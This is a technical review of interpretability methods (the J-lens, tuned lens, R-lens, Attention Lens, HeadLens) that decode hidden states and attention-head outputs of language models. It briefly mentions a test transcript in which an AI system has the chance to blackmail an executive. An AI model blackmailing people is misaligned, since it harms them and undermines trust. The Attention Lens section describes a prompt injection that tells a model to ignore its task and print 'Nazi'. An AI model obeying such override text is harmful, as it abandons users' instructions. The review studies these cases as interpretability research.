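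$$J_{\text{present}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{next}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(J_{\text{present}} + J_{\text{next}}\big) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $Jh = (3, 1)$. Normalization divides this by its root mean square, $\sqrt{5}$, and softmax gives 71% to "New" and 29% to "York". The logit lens, which reads $h$ without the correction, would give 71% to "York".

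If the two Jacobians were swapped, the state would promote "York" at the current position and "New" at the next one, but the average would be the same matrix. The J-lens therefore returns both words in either case, without their order.

### What a J-lens reading leaves out

A real fit averages pairs at many more distances into one matrix. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of source and target positions, and only 128 of them (1.6%) concern the next token. The average distance between source and target is about 42 tokens.

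Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REVEAL*, use the J-lens in a way that suits this limitation. To estimate how accessible an AI agent's recorded response was just before it began, they averaged the ranks of the response's distinct content tokens in the J-lens reading at the last position before the response. This score does not depend on the order of the words in the response.

The derivatives also miss one of the two routes by which a state affects later text, which is by changing the tokens that the model writes and then reads as input. Backpropagation runs on a fixed text, so "New" remains the next input even if a change to the state at "in" would have made the model write "Manhattan". The J-lens therefore measures only the influence that attention carries to later positions, which is the more interesting route for anyone asking whether a model stores information for later use.

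A highly ranked word is not necessarily a forecast. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes the output as content the model could put into words if the occasion arose, and warns against reading it as a next-token prediction. In one experiment with the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the J-lens returned "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where that word is at offset 4. But the state at "Jordan" depends only on the text up to that point, so the reading would have been identical if the sentence had continued with "was born in Brooklyn". The model had probably recalled a fact about Jordan that would be useful in many continuations. The word appeared at offset 4 because of how the prompt continued.

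### Comparison with the logit and tuned lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. For example, the model must infer "Mars" to answer "red" for "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun". They counted a concept as recovered if it was among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and combined the results across values of $k$ into one score.

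The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and short passages that evoke an unnamed concept, but large for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, misspelled words and rhyming couplets. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing from the couplets and the evocative passages.

Of the six sets, the couplets come closest to testing reading ahead. The concept is the rhyme word that will end the second line, and the reading is taken at the line break before that line. The other sets mostly test for steps in a calculation that the model never writes down.

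Gurnee and colleagues attribute the tuned lens's poor results to its training target, the model's own final prediction. On the planet question, the tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward, which is what the complaint that it "skips ahead" refers to. The J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but below 58% of the model's depth it returned only fragments of words. At the end of a line or a sentence, the next token is usually whitespace or something equally uninformative, so a lens that returns it reveals little.

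The complaint is fair if the aim is to find intermediate steps. But the tuned lens tries to recover the model's output, and the test excluded every concept that matched that output. When Gurnee and colleagues scored the lenses on agreement with the model's next-token distribution, the order reversed. The tuned lens was best at every layer, and the J-lens was worst through most of the model, behind even the uncorrected logit lens. They consider this desirable because the J-lens doesn't aim to predict the output.

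They also found that none of the lenses gave meaningful readings in roughly the first third of the model. The tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens there, but almost entirely through its bias vector, which is the same for every input. The lens had learned which tokens are likely in general and used little information from the state itself.

The model might still ignore a concept that a lens recovers. In the same appendix, removing J-lens directions from the state changed the model's output on the two-step questions about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues also tested more directly whether the model uses these concepts by swapping one J-lens direction for another, including in rhyming couplets.

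People outside Anthropic have run the J-lens on much smaller open models, though mostly on single examples. *J-Space* (2026) applies it to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appeared in the J-lens output at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial, applies the method to a 0.8-billion-parameter model with a French prompt about the season after summer. The J-lens ranked "season" and "summer" first or second in layers where the logit lens ranked them 999th or lower. These examples show that the method can work on small models, but two chosen prompts can't show how often it does.

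### Changing the recipe

Several choices went into the J-lens, and Gurnee and colleagues tested whether they mattered. They tried:

- counting only the effect at the present position, with attention between positions switched off
- counting only the effect at later positions
- freezing the attention patterns, so that a change to the state can alter what heads move but not where they look
- stopping at the second-to-last layer instead of the last, which became their default for Sonnet 4.5 because the last layer sometimes added noise
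- taking medians instead of means

They report fairly consistent results across the recipes they compared. Stopping at the second-to-last layer and taking means recovered slightly more concepts, and freezing attention patterns could strengthen the effect of removing a direction. The J-lens already beat the other two lenses with 10 texts, and increasing the sample to 1,000 brought only modest gains. Leaving out the first few tokens of each text made no meaningful difference.

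The present-only version matters most for reading ahead, because if it finds a later word about as well as the full J-lens does, finding that word is not evidence that attention carries it to later positions. The paper says the recipes perform similarly, which suggests that it does. But one outside reviewer concluded from the same appendix that versions limited to a single position only mildly outperform the logit lens, and that effects on later tokens explain the rest of the J-lens's advantage. A later experiment on another model is relevant to this disagreement.

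### When the average Jacobian is a regression

Gurnee and colleagues justify the averaging by its results. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, looked for a mathematical reason. They start from a different way to build a linear lens. For each hidden state $h$, let $y$ be the average of the last-layer states at the present and later positions. The matrix that best predicts $y$ from $h$, in the sense of least squares, is the ordinary regression slope:

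$$W^* = \text{Cov}(y,h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

If $y = f(h)$ for some smooth function $f$, and the hidden states follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, a result known as Stein's identity gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = W^*$$

Here $J_f$ is the Jacobian of $f$. The average local slope equals the slope of the best overall linear fit, even when $f$ is strongly curved. On this account, the J-lens approximates the best linear prediction of the average later state.

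A one-dimensional example shows how much the Gaussian assumption matters. Let $f(h) = h^3$, whose derivative is $3h^2$, and let $h$ have mean zero. The average derivative is $3\,\mathbb{E}[h^2]$, and the slope from regressing $f(h)$ on $h$ is $\mathbb{E}[h^4]/\mathbb{E}[h^2]$. For a Gaussian with variance 1, both equal 3. For a Laplace distribution with scale 1, which has heavier tails, $\mathbb{E}[h^2]$ is 2 and $\mathbb{E}[h^4]$ is 24. The average derivative is then 6 and the regression slope is 12.

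Yan and colleagues separate two errors. One arises because no linear map can reproduce the curvature of $f$, and the other because the average Jacobian isn't the best linear map when the states aren't Gaussian. On Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, both errors were largest in the early layers and shrank toward the output, which would explain why early J-lens readings are so noisy. The paper's formula for the total error adds a squared error in predicted states to a squared difference between matrices. These quantities have different units, so the reported match between theory and measurement is best taken as qualitative.

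The equality also requires the other inputs to later states to be independent of $h$. In a transformer they aren't, because those inputs include the hidden states at neighbouring positions, and the same earlier text shapes both them and $h$. A regression attributes to $h$ the effects of anything that tends to occur alongside it, whereas a derivative measures the effect of changing $h$ while the rest stays fixed. The two matrices could therefore differ even with Gaussian states. This may help explain why the J-lens and the tuned lens, which are both essentially linear maps, give such different readings. The tuned lens can use any correlation between an early state and the final prediction, while the J-lens measures only the effect of changing that state.

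### Short horizons and special positions

The average in $J_\ell$ gives each pair of positions equal weight, but pairs with larger Jacobians contribute more to it. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair, which they call its energy:

$$E_\ell(t,t') = \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right\rVert^2$$

In Qwen3-8B, a small share of pairs accounted for most of the energy, and the concentration grew with depth. The large values formed two patterns. In the first, which Yan and colleagues call short horizons, the target was at or near the source position, especially in later layers. In the second, a few positions either influenced many later positions or were influenced by many earlier ones. They call this second pattern sparse concepts when the positions are stable across texts and fall on interpretable tokens.

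Although the typical pair of positions is dozens of tokens apart, the J-lens mainly reflects short-range effects, with a few long-range exceptions. This is partly because the residual stream carries each state upward at its own position. Energy also measures the size of an effect but not its direction, so a pair of positions could have high energy in every text and still add little to the average if the effects point in different directions across texts and cancel.

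Yan and colleagues then rebuilt the J-lens from selected pairs, using 200 texts from Wikipedia. They scored it with two measures on the six kinds of task that Gurnee and colleagues had used. The first is the number of consecutive layers, counting down from the top, at which the lens's top-ranked token is the true next token. The second is the number of layer-position combinations at which the intermediate concept is in the lens's top ten.

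| Pairs used to build the lens | Next-token layers, average | Concept count, average | Concept count, two-step questions | Concept count, poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 | 16.58 | 19.54 |
| Top 50% by energy | 0.98 | 18.60 | 15.58 | 20.17 |
| Top 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 | 16.35 | 21.13 |
| Top 10% | 1.00 | 22.00 | 15.78 | 21.17 |
| Top 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 | 13.26 | 18.96 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 | 13.28 | 18.84 |
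| All except same position | 0.63 | 15.02 | 16.75 | 16.91 |

Keeping the top 10–20% of pairs raised the average concept count by about 18%. The gain came mainly from multilingual prompts, arithmetic and typos. Results on two-step questions got slightly worse. Yan and colleagues report no error margins. The count also rises when a lens repeats the same concept at more layers, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean the lens found the concept in more prompts.

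The researchers had hoped to split the J-lens into a part that predicts the next token and a part that reads concepts. Removing the same-position pairs weakened both abilities, rather than only next-token prediction as they had expected, and the concept count fell from 18.71 to 15.02. They conclude that the two abilities are more closely coupled than the energy maps suggested, and describe the work as unfinished.

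The same-position row is also relevant to the disagreement over later effects. A J-lens built without later targets kept 91% of the concept count on average and 96% for poetry. On Qwen3-8B, at least, effects on later positions seem to contribute little to most readings. A J-lens can therefore return a rhyme word at the end of a line mainly because the state has a component that would promote that word immediately in a context that called for it. Two-step questions are the exception, with a count that dropped by a fifth without later targets and held steady without same-position ones.

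*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a different way to address the problem that a single average Jacobian mixes dissimilar cases. Its J++-lens sorts the hidden states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately for each cluster, and combines the eight matrices using weights that can be positive or negative.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

One independent attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens failed. A self-described beginner fitted J-lenses to two small, old models, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million), and compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The J-lens ranked the token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small. It ranked the token higher at only 1 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, where the ranks were 220 and 221.

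The implementation was probably sound. With $J_\ell$ set to the identity, it matched the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives agreed with direct numerical estimates to within about one part in a million. But the replication mainly measured next-token prediction, and Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens worse than the logit lens on that measure at most layers of Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The J-lens's worse performance in the replication is therefore weak evidence about whether it finds intermediate concepts, which the replication didn't test.

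A second measure is harder to dismiss because it concerns later tokens. The replication scored both lenses on the next five tokens (offsets 0 to 4) at layer 9 of the small model. The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at every offset by 8 to 9 nats, a unit of log-probability. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats per token. Since the logit lens also has some loss, the J-lens probably did worse than uniform guessing, which would mean it gave high probability to wrong tokens. On the medium model, the gap grew with distance, from 5.0 nats at offset 0 to 7.3 at offset 4. The J-lens isn't trained to give well-calibrated probabilities, and it might have done better on a rank-based score. Still, this is a direct comparison at separate offsets, and it doesn't support using the J-lens as a future-token lens on models of this size.

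The first fit used 30 texts, against 1,000 in the original work. The small sample is unlikely to be the main cause of the J-lens's poor performance, because refitting with 150 texts changed almost nothing, and on Sonnet 4.5 ten texts had been enough to beat the other lenses. Leaving out the opening tokens of each text mattered far more. The typical rank of the right token in early layers improved from 8,320 to 1,937 when the fit skipped the first 16 positions, and to 408 when it skipped 32, but the J-lens still lost at every layer. The size of the improvement suggests that a few unusual positions dominated the average, as Yan and colleagues found on Qwen3-8B. On Sonnet 4.5, however, leaving out the opening tokens had made no meaningful difference.

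The model's final steps add a fixed bias to the scores of both lenses, and this bias correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Some of a lens's apparent accuracy, when measured by rank, can therefore come from favouring common tokens. At the lowest layer, subtracting the bias worsened the right token's rank from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens, but the logit lens stayed ahead.

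The second is a false success. When the author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each $J_\ell$, the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top predictions included only nine different tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries came from two dimensions of GPT-2's hidden state already known to have abnormally large values. The lens was predicting common tokens regardless of the input, which scored well on the rank measure.

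### The R-lens

The J-lens gives poor readings in early layers, either because those layers contain little that the model could put into words or because the method fails to read what is there. *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* argues for the second explanation. It assumes that errors accumulate as backpropagation passes through many nonlinear functions, so they are largest in the early layers.

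The R-lens keeps the J-lens recipe and changes only the backward pass. The model's actual outputs stay the same. The changes come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing outputs back to inputs, which *RelP* (2025) had already used in place of ordinary gradients to locate the components behind a model's behaviour. In models without specialized expert layers there are three:

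1. Normalization divides a state by its size. The backward pass treats that size as a constant.
2. The activation function in a feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input. The backward pass treats this factor as a constant too.
3. Where a feed-forward layer multiplies two branches together, the backward pass gives each branch half the credit.

The J-lens can be interpreted as a first-order causal effect. This interpretation holds only loosely for the R-lens, because its matrix is no longer an average of true derivatives.

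The comparison used two-step questions, multilingual prompts, evocative passages, typos and rhyming couplets, and measured how often the concept was in the top ten at each layer. The R-lens did better than the J-lens on every model except the smallest dense model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model. Dense models use all their weights for every token, while mixture-of-experts models use only some. The R-lens's advantage grew with model size. In the prompt about Michael Jordan, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and at layer 20 with the J-lens. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never returned it at that token. On nearly all models, removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than removing J-lens directions did.

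The accompanying release, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, contains matched pairs of lenses for eight models, which makes the comparison easy to check. The team fitted both lenses in each pair to the same 25 texts, stopping at the second-to-last layer and skipping the first four positions. The release also includes a template lens, which scores whole phrases. The matching is less exact for mixture-of-experts models. For two of the three, the team tried several versions of the R-lens and kept the one that read best, but made no comparable selection for the J-lens. One of those two is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the R-lens had its largest advantage, so some of that advantage may come from tuning.

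Most concepts that the R-lens finds in early layers also appear in J-lens readings at higher layers, so the R-lens is mainly useful for showing when in the computation a concept forms. It still returns a list of words without offsets, and finding "basketball" at layer 4 instead of layer 20 does not make it more of a forecast.

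## Decoding what an attention head writes

If the model stores a forecast at one position, only attention heads can carry it directly to later ones. The lenses described so far read hidden states, which sum the contributions of many components. A lens for a single head reads only that head's contribution, so it might show which head copies a stored rhyme word to the end of the line. Most head lenses target offset 0, so they don't read ahead.

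### How a head forms its output

A head output $o_t$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, multiplied by the head's output matrix $W_O$. If $a_{t,s}$ is the attention weight that the head at position $t$ gives to position $s$, then

$$z_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\,W_V h_s, \qquad o_t = W_O z_t$$

The weights are positive and sum to 1. In practice, software usually joins the $z$ vectors of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, show why a single head can still be isolated. The large matrix consists of one block per head, so the product is a sum:

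$$W_O\,[z^1; \dots; z^H] = W_O^1 z^1 + \dots + W_O^H z^H$$

Setting every other head's numbers to zero before multiplying leaves exactly what one head adds to the stream.

A head's attention weights, or attention pattern, show which tokens it reads from, and its output is what it writes. Che and colleagues studied both in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, as it counted objects in pictures. They measured each head's importance by replacing its output with the one it produced for an image with a different count, then recording how the answers' scores changed. The most important of the 784 heads placed only 3% of its attention on the image, but when they decoded its output into words, the correct count was among the top ten tokens 83% of the time. Another important head placed 90% of its attention on the image, but its decoded output included the correct count only 10% of the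 time. A researcher who looked only at attention patterns would probably have picked the wrong head as the one that writes the count.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) classifies attention patterns as correlational evidence, which can suggest hypotheses that researchers must then test by intervening. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) estimates attention patterns without running the model. It uses GPT-2's weights to calculate which tokens each head tends to attend to. For example, when the tokenizer has split "sapiens" in two, a head may attend from "iens" to "sap". This method identifies heads that could help reassemble words, but it doesn't show what they write after attending to the first half.

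### Projecting the output directly

The simplest way to decode a head output is to multiply it by the model's unembedding, with no training. Researchers call this direct logit attribution when they use it to measure how much a head contributes to a token's final score (its logit). Because the residual stream is a sum, the score splits into contributions from the original token vector $e$, each head output $o^i$ and each feed-forward output $m^j$. If $w_v$ is the unembedding row for token $v$, and $\sigma$ is the number by which the final normalization divides the state, then

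$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{w_v \cdot e}{\sigma} + \sum_i \frac{w_v \cdot o^i}{\sigma} + \sum_j \frac{w_v \cdot m^j}{\sigma}$$

with the normalization's other fixed operations folded into $w_v$. For a given run, this split is exact. It shows how much of the score for "York" came directly from each head at that position. Only differences between tokens matter, because softmax ignores any amount added equally to every score.

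The method misses everything a head does through later layers, so it can overlook a head that is essential to the answer but writes nothing that resembles the answer in the unembedding. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) used direct attribution to find the head that contributed most to the correct tokens in an encoder-decoder transformer. That head attended to the encoder tokens that the model was about to predict. But to find which earlier heads determined where it attended, the researchers had to ablate heads (remove their outputs) and measure how well it still attended to the right tokens.

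Direct projection tends to return noise for such heads. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls the underlying assumption basis alignment, meaning that the vector must already be in the form that the unembedding reads. This assumption is most likely to hold near the model's final layer. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested direct projection on LLaVA-1.5-7B, another vision-language model, using the five most influential heads for each example. Most of these heads returned words related to the model's answer, but some returned nothing interpretable.

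Noise can also come from normalizing the head output by itself. Direct attribution divides the head output by the size of the whole final state, so a head that writes very little gets a small contribution. Normalizing the head output separately and then applying softmax, as the logit lens does with a hidden state, scales a tiny output up to normal size. Its top words can then get probabilities as high as those from a head that matters.

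### Attention Lens

To get more readable results than the unembedding gave, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Lens*, trained a separate decoder for each head. They used GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so they needed 144 lenses. Each lens $L_{\ell,i}$ is a matrix that maps the output of head $i$ in layer $\ell$ straight to a score for each of about 50,000 tokens. They trained it to match the model's own final prediction at the same position:

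$$L^*_{\ell,i} = \arg\min_L\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(L(o^{\ell,i})\,\big\|\,O\big)$$

Here $O$ is the model's final output, and both sides stand for probability distributions. The text came from Book Corpus, a collection of books. Sakarvadia and colleagues suspected that the choice of text greatly affects what a lens learns, and planned to match it to the model's own training data. Pettyjohn and colleagues later changed the training text for their own lenses and saw almost no difference in fit, though they didn't study this systematically.

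Each lens has about 38 million weights. Together the lenses have about 5.5 billion, more than 30 times as many as GPT-2 Small. Training the 12 lenses of one layer took about 1,200 GPU-hours, or roughly 14,400 for the whole model. Pettyjohn and colleagues calculate that the same design for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would need about 538 billion weights.

Much of this size is unnecessary. A GPT-2 Small head produces only 64 numbers before its output matrix expands them to 768, so its outputs vary in at most 64 directions. A lens that read those 64 numbers could produce the same readings with about 3.2 million weights.

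#### The examples from layer 9, head 8

Sakarvadia and colleagues illustrate the method mainly with head 8 in layer 9. In their first example, GPT-2 Small completes "The first Black president of the United States was a member of the" with "Ku Klux Klan", and the head's top 50 tokens include "Negro", "Confederacy", "Railroad" and "Confederate". Sakarvadia and colleagues suggest that this could prompt researchers to investigate the head as a source of racial bias. The lead is reasonable, but the four tokens were picked from 50, and the paper doesn't report whether removing the head made the completion less likely.

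The second example concerns prompt injection, in which someone inserts text to override a model's instructions. For a request to correct the sentence "The apple are red", the lens returned mostly punctuation and common words such as "and", "a" and "in". After the team added an instruction to ignore everything else and print "Nazi", the top tokens included "German", "Holocaust", "Reich" and "Nazi".

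The added text ends with the word "Nazi", so the head may have responded only to that word. Without a comparison, such as a harmless history question ending in the same word, the example doesn't show that the lens detects an attack. The lens may have listed common words for the original request because the head's output contained little information about the next token. In that case, the lens can best reduce its training loss by predicting tokens that are common everywhere.

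The paper has no quantitative evaluation of the lenses and no causal test. Sakarvadia and colleagues report that the lens readings seemed richer than those from the unembedding, and compare the two for one head in layer 10. They planned to measure whether the directions important to a lens were also important to the model, and called this an essential step.

Sakarvadia's master's thesis, *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024), repeats most of the paper without adding an evaluation. In an earlier chapter, she had already found racist associations by projecting the outputs of GPT-2 heads, including head 8 in layer 9, through the model's own matrix. She judged this projection sufficient for that work, while acknowledging that the matrix isn't tuned to read intermediate layers. So at least some of the discoveries she attributes to head readings did not require a trained lens. She also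 cautions that a trained probe may reveal only a correlation, and recommends using its readings to guide changes to the model and checking that the output responds as expected.

### What the training objective rewards

A lens trained to predict the model's output from one head can learn what usually follows the information in that head. It may then return words that the head did not contribute.

Suppose a head only copies the previous token. In the text "Madison Square Garden", it writes "Madison" at the position of "Square". The lens is trained to match the model's final prediction at that position, which is "Garden". But the lens receives only the head's output, which contains no information about the current token, "Square", so it must make the same prediction at every position that immediately follows "Madison".

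Say that 80% of those positions contain "Square" and 20% contain "Avenue". To keep the arithmetic simple, let the model choose only between "Garden" and "in". After "Square", it gives "Garden" a probability of 90%, and after "Avenue", 10%. The best possible lens then compromises between the two cases. If the training loss puts the model's distribution first in the KL divergence, the lens averages the probabilities:

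$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

When the lens's distribution comes first, as Sakarvadia and colleagues write it, the compromise is a weighted geometric mean, which gives "Garden" 79%. In either order, the lens decodes "Garden" from a head that wrote only "Madison".

The head does help the model predict "Garden", because later layers need "Madison" to identify the square. But those layers make the connection to "Garden" in the model, and the lens has learned its own version of that connection from the training examples. In "Madison Avenue", the head writes the same vector at "Avenue", so the lens again returns "Garden", although the model now gives it a low probability.

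Sakarvadia and colleagues questioned this objective themselves. They note that feed-forward layers seem to store knowledge while attention heads retrieve it. They argue that a lens for heads should therefore connect a head's output to the model's input rather than to the model's prediction. They still trained their lenses on the prediction, left the alternative for future work, and called the choice of objective an open problem.

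Their alternative, a lens trained to recover input tokens, would probably correctly return "Madison" for the copying head. But it could fail on a head that retrieves something absent from the prompt. For example, if earlier layers have added "basketball" to the hidden state at "Jordan", a head can carry "basketball" to a later position, but the lens might return "Jordan".

A third option is to train on what the attention layer writes. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) does this for CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The method gives each head its own encoder, which expresses the head's activity as a combination of many features. An optional penalty in the training loss keeps most of those features at or near zero. A shared decoder is trained to reconstruct the attention layer's total output from all the heads' features. That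 output depends only on what the heads computed, so the training can't reward an encoder for predicting what the model will do later. The drawback is that the method produces numbered features rather than words, so someone still has to work out what each feature represents.

### One map for all the heads in a layer

In their study of counting, Che and colleagues introduced a cheaper method called HeadLens. For each layer, they train one affine map $T_\ell$, as in the tuned lens, to predict the model's final output from the combined output of all the heads. To read a single head, they isolate its output and apply the same map, followed by the model's normal final steps:

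$$\text{HeadLens}(o^{\ell,i}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(T_\ell(o^{\ell,i}))\big)$$

They compared this with their own version of Attention Lens on 2,000 images of coloured polygons. Unlike the original, their version reads each head's 128 numbers before the output matrix and reuses the model's unembedding. These changes make each lens much smaller.

| | Attention Lens, as rebuilt by Che and colleagues | HeadLens |
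|---|---|---|
| Maps trained | 784, one per head | 28, one per layer |
| Total weights | 362 million | 360 million |
| Training steps | 235,200 | 14,000 |
| Time | 2,385 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Agreement with the model's top token, average over heads | 40.5% | 15.7% |

The higher agreement of Attention Lens is a reason for caution. In a related test on images of black dots, only 43 of the 784 heads (5.5%) had more than a small effect on the model's count. Yet with Attention Lens, heads throughout the upper half of the model seemed to predict the answer well. Many heads probably contain some information about the count that the model doesn't use. Memorization may also have contributed, because each lens had about 460,000 weights and was trained on a small set of images.

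Che and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared map, which they argue can't force each head to imitate the final output. But the weight totals are nearly equal, which suggests another explanation. The 28 heads in a layer produce $28 \times 128 = 3{,}584$ numbers, exactly the width of the residual stream. If the layer's output matrix is invertible, a single full-width map can treat each head as differently as 28 separate maps could. The difference arises because HeadLens trains on all the heads at once. When several heads contain the same information, the separate lenses can each learn to predict the answer from it, whereas the shared map has to divide the prediction among the heads. This is like the difference between many regressions with one variable each and one regression with all the variables.

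Joint training only reduces the problem with the objective, because the target is still the model's final output. If the copying head were the only source of "Madison" in its layer, a HeadLens map could also learn to turn that word into "Garden".

HeadLens also normalizes each head's result separately and adds the map's full bias to every head. If a head writes almost nothing, its reading will mostly reflect the bias. The size of each head's contribution is largely lost, which undermines Che and colleagues' claim that HeadLens measures a head's causal contribution.

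The better evidence for HeadLens is that its readings match an independent test. Both methods gave high scores to heads 24 to 26 in layer 26, though HeadLens made them stand out more clearly. These were also the three most important heads when Che and colleagues replaced head outputs. However, half of the 20 most important heads put the correct count first for at most 5% of the images. Che and colleagues think that many of these heads pass on visual information that later layers turn into a number. If so, using a lens to look for the answer will miss heads that the model depends on.

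*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) uses heads as part of the lens. Its VerbalLens multiplies an internal vector by a matrix to approximate what a chosen group of heads would write if they attended to it, then applies the logit lens. This can make a vector readable when the logit lens alone can't. But the result is hypothetical, because those heads may not have attended to the vector in the actual run.

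### Head readings in larger models

Pettyjohn and colleagues used a method much like HeadLens on language models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained lenses on the total output of each attention layer, then applied them to the outputs of individual heads. For 200 toxic prompts, they counted how many of each head's top 50 tokens appeared on a list of toxic words.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, five heads accounted for about 35% of the toxic tokens. The same head ranked first with all three kinds of trained lens and in all three training runs of each. The team then tested the readings by setting the outputs of the 15 highest-ranked heads to zero and measuring the toxicity of the model's generated text.

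| How the 15 heads were chosen | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Main trained lens | −16.7% |
| Same lens design, trained only on the model's most likely tokens | +0.4% |
| Full-size tuned lens | −0.8% |
| Logit lens | −7.3% |
| At random | +5.2% |

The main lens did best, but the untrained logit lens beat the other two trained lenses. All four lenses agreed on the strongest head, so the differences must come from the other heads they chose. Each result comes from a single run, and Pettyjohn and colleagues warn that differences of a few points may be noise. The full-size lens was also at a disadvantage, because the team had trained it on hidden states rather than attention outputs.

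In the 70-billion-parameter model, the top five heads accounted for only about 10% of the toxic tokens. In a test on 40 prompts, removing the 15 highest-ranked heads lowered toxicity by 4.1%, compared with 0.5% for random heads. Pettyjohn and colleagues do not consider this a real difference. They conclude that removing a few heads works only when the behaviour is concentrated in them.

The rankings from direct projection also diverged from those of the main trained lens as models grew. The rank correlation across all heads fell from 0.73 in GPT-2 to 0.12 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.02 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Much of this drop comes from the many heads that produce almost no toxic tokens, whose order is arbitrary. At 70 billion parameters, the two methods still chose the same top five heads, so direct projection can still help find the strongest heads in a large model,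 even if its ranking of the rest is mostly noise.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, altering the outputs of feed-forward layers reduced toxicity by 34%, about three times as much as the original method of altering attention heads.

### Checking a head reading

Suppose a trained lens returns "Garden" for some head. The following steps test whether the head contributes that word:

1. **Compare with direct projection.** Calculate the head's direct contribution to the score for "Garden", dividing by the size of the actual final state. If "Garden" also ranks highly here, the trained lens did not invent the connection.
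2. **Change the text.** Run the lens on cases such as "Madison Avenue", where the usual association fails. If it still returns "Garden", it may be completing a familiar phrase. Head outputs from unrelated text provide a further baseline, the mismatched-state control.
3. **Ablate the head.** Replace its output with its average over many texts and measure how far the probability of "Garden" falls. Setting the output to zero is simpler, but it may put the model in a state it never normally encounters.
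4. **Compare the size of the drop.** "Garden" should lose more probability than equally likely words that the lens did not return, and more than it loses when other heads in the same layer are ablated.

Ablation alone is not enough to confirm that a head wrote a particular token. Removing the copying head would make "Garden" less likely even though the head never wrote it, because later layers would no longer receive "Madison". The mistaken reading would therefore pass the third step, and only the first two steps could expose it.

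| Named token in direct projection? | Probability falls after ablation? | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The head directly promotes the token |
| No | Yes | The head writes something that later layers use to predict the token |
| Yes | No | The head promotes the token, but other components make up for its loss |
| No | No | The lens may have supplied the token, or other heads contain the same information |

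If ablating a head has little effect, the result is hard to interpret because several heads often do the same work. In the LLaVA-1.5-7B study, removing any single head made little difference to the answer for most images, even though heads as a group carried information from the image to the text. Removing several heads together can reveal this overlap, but it doesn't show what each one contributed.

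## Decoding hidden states into phrases with trained decoders

A lens that scores single tokens has no entry for a word that the tokenizer splits into pieces. Gurnee and colleagues show this with a transcript in which an AI system has the chance to blackmail an executive. The J-lens's top entries at one position include "black" and "ext", and the reader has to guess that these are the beginnings of longer words. On a question that requires the model to infer "photosynthesis", the J-lens returns "phot" at best.

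Combining a word's tokens doesn't solve the problem. Gurnee and colleagues tried averaging the tokens' J-lens scores, which did not help. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that averaging the tokens' vectors also ignores their order, so "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector. Gradients don't extend easily to whole words either, because the probability of writing "photosynthesis" depends on the model having already written "phot". Researchers would have to sample the first tokens before they could compute a gradient for the rest.

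Several groups have therefore built decoders for whole words and phrases. These range from one that chooses from a fixed list of words to language models that can generate any text. The less constrained a decoder's output is, the more it can include information from the decoder's own training rather than from the hidden state.

### Template lens

The template lens represents a word by the average hidden state that comes just before it. Gurnee and colleagues listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each one. The word had to be the natural continuation of every passage but could not appear in it. They ran the model on the passages for a word $w$ and averaged the states at the last position, which gives a vector $\mu_w$ for each layer. They then centered and whitened it:

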